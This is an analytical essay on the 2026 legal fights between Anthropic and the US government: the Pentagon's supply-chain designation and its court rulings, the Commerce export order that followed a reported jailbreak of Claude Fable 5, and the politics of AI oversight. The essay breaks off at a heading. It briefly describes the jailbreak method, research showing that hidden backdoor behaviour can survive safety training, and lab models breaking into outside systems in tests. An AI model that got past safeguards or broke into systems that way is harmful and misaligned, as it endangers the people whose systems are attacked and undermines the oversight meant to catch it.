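The Pentagon's main argument was about who commands the armed forces. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws that soldiers must follow, but nobody elects a software supplier. The Pentagon denied that it wanted mass surveillance of Americans or weapons without human supervision, according to Fox News. But "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning, and officials did not want to depend on a company's interpretation of it in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations,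 said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception, but a commander might not have time to call.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also thought "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because Congress wrote the existing laws before AI could analyse so much information about so many people. A legal programme might therefore still be what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that it was free to choose another supplier and repeatedly offered to help it switch.

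The limits would probably have had little practical effect. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use, so it could have complained of a breach of contract only if it had learned of one. And if the Pentagon had no interest in the two uses, the limits would hardly have restricted it. The principle mattered more to both sides, since other suppliers could ask for any terms Anthropic obtained.

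### An ultimatum with two threats

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the same post, he barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

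Michael completed the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He cited the company's contract demands, its statements to the press and its questions about how the military was using Claude as reasons for distrust. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

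### Why the case went to two courts

Hegseth used two statutes that the government had rarely applied. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one publicly reported earlier use of either, in September 2025.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any federal agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
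| Warning to the company | Not required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to reply, with an exception for urgent cases |
| Where a company sues | An ordinary federal trial court | The federal appeals court in Washington |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion upheld, 25 September |

Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service broke into classified networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. The law covers the risk that an adversary will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. The 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, defines the risk more broadly to also include manipulating a product.

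Under the 2018 law, challenges go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). The older law has no such rule, so Anthropic went to a trial judge in California to challenge the designation under that law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It filed both cases on 9 March.

### Opposite results in the spring

On 26 March Lin issued the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order*, which barred the agencies from carrying out any of the measures in the case until the court had decided it. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers by ordinary means.

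On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. In the order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court compared the harm each side would suffer before a final ruling. In its view, Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas suspending the exclusion would have put judges in charge of how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness". But the court had not yet decided whether the exclusion was legal, and it agreed to hear the case quickly.

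According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the combined effect was that Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies. Defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

The government's behaviour was less consistent. In April Anthropic gave government partners access to its new model, Mythos, and Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model.

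### The August judgment against the government

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts.

Anthropic's central claim was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have done the same thing even without the speech.

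The government answered that it was reacting to a business decision. It said Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without penalty, and the trouble began only when the company refused the contract terms. This is the government's best argument, and the timing alone doesn't refute it, because Anthropic announced its refusal and criticised the Pentagon's demands in the same statement.

The documents are stronger evidence for Anthropic. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth complained in his post of arrogance, "sanctimonious rhetoric" and ideology. The Pentagon had also accepted the two limits for about two years without recording any security concern about them. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

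Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process under the Fifth Amendment. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, so the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic could have used that chance to correct a basic error about its control over its models. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon also tests each new version before approving it.

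During the case, the government stopped relying on the danger of a shutdown in the middle of an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow the company's own moral views. This concern is more serious, because Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that standard safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour deliberately trained into a model. Passing a test therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. But any lab could hide something in its model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other labs' models. Its argument then rested on its distrust of Anthropic, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to sabotage anything or planned to.

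The judgment found several violations of the 2011 law. In Lin's view, the law covers covert attacks by adversaries and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, but the letters did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with the company.

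Anthropic did not win everything. Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers and dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. The judgment also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Thayer (2026) defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for telling the Treasury to stop using Claude or forbidding a defence contractor to use it for unrelated work.

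### The September ruling for the government

The appeal judges had shown they were divided at a hearing on 19 May. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

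On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. Its main finding, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), was that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its own or its contractors' systems presented a risk covered by the 2018 law. The majority also held that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of the secretary's job.

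The wording of the 2018 law helped the government because the risk can come from "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. A lab that secretly trained a model to refuse lawful orders could also be said to manipulate it, even if the lab acted from conscience rather than hostility. Henderson dissented on this point and concluded that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

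The majority also let Hegseth act before hearing from Anthropic, under the law's exception for urgent cases. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which makes the urgency harder to believe. The government can reasonably reply that replacing software already built into military systems takes time even when the danger is real. It is harder to explain why officials who had negotiated with Anthropic for months could not have sent it the four-page memorandum a few days earlier.

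A month earlier, the same appeals court had ruled for Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It held that the government should have given Hesai notice and a chance to reply before listing it. Lin had relied on that decision. The Hesai case involved a different statute, but the contrast gives Anthropic one of its better arguments for another hearing.

### The request for a rehearing

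On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with the same three judges or with the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's.

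The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition. Under the federal appeal rules, the government may answer such a petition only if the court asks it to. By early December, neither an answer nor a decision had become public.

A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a full rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this to happen because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, especially since full rehearings are rare and Morse chose cases in which the judges stepped in. If the court refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

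### What the rulings decide

The two courts reviewed separate orders, so both rulings can stand for now.

| Government action | What it covered | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | All federal use of Claude | Unlawful (Lin) |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful (Lin) |
| Designation under the 2011 law | National security systems | Unlawful (Lin) |
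| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them | Lawful (D.C. Circuit), rehearing requested |

Both courts accept that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers. They disagree about how much evidence it needs to officially call one of them a danger, and whether the evidence against Anthropic was real or an excuse. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the statutes and in how far the judges trusted the Pentagon on security. Those differences explain less of the constitutional conflict, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and relied largely on the same memorandum.

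The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for other companies than Lin's judgment does. Every challenge under the 2018 law goes to that court, so its reading of the law will apply to the next excluded supplier unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Other judges don't have to follow Lin's judgment, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

Neither court decided whether the government can force a lab to supply or retrain a model. Lin discussed the Defense Production Act only as evidence of the government's motives, reasoning that officials would hardly have threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security if they believed it was a saboteur. The ruling therefore gives officials a reason not to threaten both to compel a lab and to exclude it, since a court may use one threat to discredit the other.

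In a future dispute over compulsion, a lab could also cite Lin's judgment to argue that public statements about a contract remain protected speech, while the government could cite the D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon.

### Contractors and rival labs

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, mostly because other customers would leave. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

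These were Anthropic's own figures, and Lin's injunction prevented most of the predicted loss. Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests that a ban confined to the Pentagon did not cripple the company. A smaller lab that depended on defence work might not have survived long enough to win in court.

Contractors have difficulty separating defence work from everything else. A company may use one coding assistant for both its military and its civilian products, and may find it easier to stop using Claude than to prove that none of its output reached the Pentagon. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. The exclusion can thus have some of the effect of the wider ban that Lin struck down.

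Contractors also face more uncertainty. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk. A supplier that wants to limit how the Pentagon uses its product now has to consider whether asking could get it excluded.

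OpenAI was the first to benefit, announcing an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the agreement also reflected the company's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreement's technical safeguards as "safety theater". The deal suggests that the Pentagon would accept wording on the same two subjects as long as it did not limit lawful uses.

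Some employees of rival labs supported Anthropic. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief for it in a personal capacity, and a group of 38 AI workers warned Lin's court that the punishment would discourage open debate about AI's dangers. Their employers had won business from the dispute, but a lab that accepts the Pentagon's terms can still be excluded. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can use the 2018 law against any supplier whose future models it has some reason to distrust.

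## The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By that Friday night it had taken both offline for every customer, because the US government had ordered it to keep the models from foreign nationals.

Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Fable was available to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Fable did not return until 1 July.

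### How the order worked

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces regulations on exports of goods, software and technical information that have both civilian and military uses. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items and the countries for which an exporter needs a licence. A Biden administration rule would have added some model weights to the list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

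BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, and officials don't have to publish the letter or invite comments first. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about products for China.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, was that Anthropic get a licence, until further notice, to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. A wilful violation of the 2018 act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than the penalty for disobeying a Defense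 Production Act order.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. This rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, showing controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco counts as exporting them to India. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but many researchers at AI labs do, including some at Anthropic.

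### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest that a request came from Chicago, but it can't show whether the user is Canadian.

Business customers posed a harder problem. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, which foreign employees may use without logging in to the AI platform. A hospital software company, for example, might send Anthropic requests from thousands of nurses whose names Anthropic never sees. Because one mistake could bring a penalty, shutting down completely was the only safe way to comply that evening.

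The order was not formally a ban, because Anthropic could apply for licences, but the company had none when the requirement took effect. The order could also have made it slower to fix whatever weakness worried the government. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on the model itself might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

A lab that had already verified its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order. But it would first have to collect identity documents from millions of people who now need only an email address, and it would still lose its foreign customers.

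### Doubts about the legal authority

Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, wrote one of the first analyses of the order, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, for Just Security. Egan did not consider the use of a private letter new, since the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters. But those letters usually concern particular foreign customers, and Egan called the breadth of this one "unprecedented". The government had not explained the threat or why it had singled out Anthropic, which encouraged speculation that it was punishing the company over the Pentagon dispute. Egan suggested that the government publish guidance on the danger and how a lab could remove it.

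Egan, who had not seen the letter, expected it to rely on a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick instead cited two other grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power in the 2018 act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on exports that might be diverted to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for the second ground, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

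The authority also depends on what Anthropic would be exporting when someone used Fable. There are three possibilities.

| Possible export | Argument for control | Main difficulty | Who would need a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | Ordinary users never receive them | Foreign staff who work with the weights |
| Dangerous answers | They may contain information needed for controlled hacking tools | The letter restricted the models, whatever they were answering | Foreign users who ask for such help |
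| Any use of the model | Users can copy its abilities through distillation | BIS has treated remote use of software as a service | All foreign users |

Lutnick's order needed the broadest theory, which is also the weakest. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which implies its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

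Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also rejects the argument that each use of a model is an export because someone could distill the model, or copy it by asking it a huge number of questions. It compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. Giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export under the regulations, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code. The analogy is good, but distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

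Other laws fit no better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### Notice and court review

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), cites a requirement for interagency review and public notice when the government identifies an emerging technology to control. They asked whether the department had followed this requirement and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to respond.

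S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. That may be true of the ordinary letters BIS sends about chips, but it is harder to accept for a letter that also relied on the emerging technology power. An export control expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used that power before.

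A customer, rather than Anthropic, took the order to court. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawsuits, has employees in Canada who lost access to Fable. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the general law on challenging federal agencies, so a challenger usually has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress granted.

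The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which probably left the judge with nothing to suspend. Legion could argue that the case still matters because the department may issue a similar order. The legal theory behind the order remains untested in court, so officials can use it again.

### The government's account

David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the export order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the order as a last resort.

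In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the president's new order on voluntary testing, and they thought the company had dismissed their concerns. According to administration officials, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave users of Fable the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

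The government had good reason to worry about any jailbreak. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable runs on the same model, only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. An official who heard of one successful bypass could reasonably fear that others would follow within days.

### Anthropic's account and the experts' letter

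Anthropic said the order contained no specific details of the danger, and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials also gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

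These accounts may describe the same conversation. If Anthropic wouldn't withdraw Fable within 90 minutes without seeing the evidence, the company could have thought it was asking for an explanation while officials thought it was refusing.

The evidence on the seriousness of the jailbreak is better, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This suggests that withdrawing Fable did little to keep these particular abilities from a foreign army, but it doesn't rule out a more dangerous jailbreak that nobody had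 found.

Security specialists backed Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that more than 100 people signed, including leaders from Nvidia and Adobe. They called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and argued that removing a strong defensive tool without good reason helped America's adversaries. They also asked for an open, scientific process to assess risks. The signatories knew the field well, but many used such tools in their work, and they may not have seen all the government's evidence.

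Anthropic said the government should be able to block the release of unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### The terms of the return

The restrictions ended in two stages after Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models.

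Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate.

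Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the terms of the withdrawal letter. Anthropic promised to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The department set no criteria for doing so and offered no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

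Anthropic also announced it would give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and provide staff and computing power for government testing. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests a licensing requirement, which the president's order of 2 June had disclaimed for AI models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June letter created such a requirement, with even less process than the voluntary scheme.

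### Pressure on other labs

No other lab is publicly known to have received a similar order. But "is informed" letters are confidential, so outsiders might not know about one.

The threat of a letter may be enough to make a company restrict a release. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a restricted launch at the government's request. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer and allow only about 20 at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Lutnick had called Altman to warn against a public release without approval. OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term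 default".

When a congressman asked how the government could make the next lab come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

Five Democratic senators objected in August to decisions that nobody could predict. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they warned that customers who fear losing American models overnight may choose Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though share prices move for many reasons. They asked the administration to set public standards and let companies rebut the evidence and appeal.

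BIS has since shown that it can regulate remote computing through published rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies to every exporter. It controls chips according to their use, so it does not rely on treating remote use of a computer as an export. It does not set standards for releasing AI models.

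### Why stopping a model is easier than ordering one

The government took Fable off the market with one letter. The Pentagon, by contrast, never carried out its February threat to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits, and an order to retrain the model would have depended on an untested reading of the law and on researchers willing to do the work. An order to withdraw a model requires no skill or enthusiasm from the company, and officials can check within minutes whether it has obeyed.

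Delay also helps the government when it stops a release, because the company loses sales every day while a court considers the case. A lab that refuses to build something, by contrast, can keep selling its existing products until officials obtain an order and enforce it.

By threatening to stop a product, officials can get some of what they couldn't easily order. Anthropic built a new filter, made its model refuse more requests and promised staff and computing power, all formally by agreement. Officials would take a greater risk if they used the same method for demands unrelated to exports. If they withheld a licence until a lab accepted autonomous weapons, the lab could argue that the security concern was a pretext, as Anthropic successfully did before Judge Lin. Officials' leverage also depends on the lab wanting to sell. A lab that kept its best model for its own research would lose no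 customers under such a letter, though its foreign researchers would still need licences.

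## How politics changes cooperation between firms and governments

A lab's willingness to work with a government can change much faster than the law does. Five conditions might explain these changes: which party governs, how dangerous the technology seems, what employees and the public want, who can reach the president, and what rival firms are doing. Several usually change at once, but in a few cases one changed sharply while most of the others stayed roughly constant.

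### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify objects in drone video. When Google's part in it became public in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

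Google's 2018 decision to leave Project Maven is the strongest evidence of employees' power, because the president was the same and the Pentagon's wishes had not changed. The employees who signed the protest letter were less than 5 percent of the workforce of Google's parent company, but Google was competing hard for AI researchers. Giving in also cost Google little, since the contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million and its parent had revenue of $137 billion that year. The project continued with other contractors.

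Google later returned to defence work. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped its promise about weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. By then the contracts were larger, rivals had taken military work, and layoffs across the industry had made it riskier for staff to quit. Employees seem to have the most influence when they are hard to replace and the contract is small.

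In the summer of 2026, lab employees pressed for more government involvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some for several weeks.

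Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses, but both may have been responses to recent tests in which the labs' models broke into outside systems. Amodei also signed the letter, so it was not just staff pressing their managers.

### From Biden's commitments to Trump's repeal

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. Nine more companies joined over the next year. In 2025 a group led by Jennifer Wang scored all 16 on what they had disclosed publicly. The average was just over half the available points, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting weights. A company could have scored zero because it kept its security measures private, so the scores are better evidence of weak disclosure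 than of broken promises.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release.

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris the next month that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said its standards would no longer limit innovators.

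The change of government best explains why Washington ended the legal requirement for labs to share test results in January 2025, since the labs and their models were much the same as they had been a month earlier. The new administration also took a more hostile tone towards safety rules, but several labs were still voluntarily sharing models with the government's testers at CAISI in May 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

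### The reversal after Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave only about 50 organisations access. White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120. By May they were discussing a formal government review of new models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI early access to their new models.

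This reversal is the clearest case for perceived threat as the cause of a policy change, because the president, the governing party and most of the officials were the same as before. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that Biden's regulations on AI and cloud companies were small compared with the programme Trump's officials later built. The think tank is close to the Democrats and has a reason to stress the contrast, but the administration did reverse its policy.

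The officials' motives are less clear. They also objected to wider access to Mythos because they feared Anthropic would not have enough compute left for government users, which the company denied. Fear does not always lead governments to regulate. The Trump administration feared both hackers, which may make a government want to review models, and falling behind China, which may make it want them released quickly.

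### The signing that Trump called off

Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing AI models. Under the draft, labs could choose to give national security agencies a model up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly criticised the idea.

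On 21 May Trump called off the signing of the order while technology executives were travelling to Washington for it. According to press accounts that Kahn summarises, David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had phoned Trump to object. Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, had reportedly told officials earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. But he then warned Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China.

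Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised version. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four main steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
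3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Sacks's objection may partly explain this, but so do limits on the president's legal authority. Just Security notes that the president could not have required licences without a statute, and the order cites none for the purpose.

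*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the abandoned draft "nearly identical" to the order Trump signed, while *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the draft as broader. Both descriptions are fair. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable changes in the section on frontier models. The signed order cut the access period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and required agencies to consult the commerce secretary.

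This is strong evidence that personal access to the president can stop a policy within hours. It is weaker evidence that the callers won the shorter period they wanted, since other officials could have asked for it. Their success was also brief, because the 12 June export order against Anthropic was much harsher than anything in the draft.

Political donations did not guarantee special treatment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In June 2026, officials still made OpenAI limit its next model.

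### What firms have done since the order

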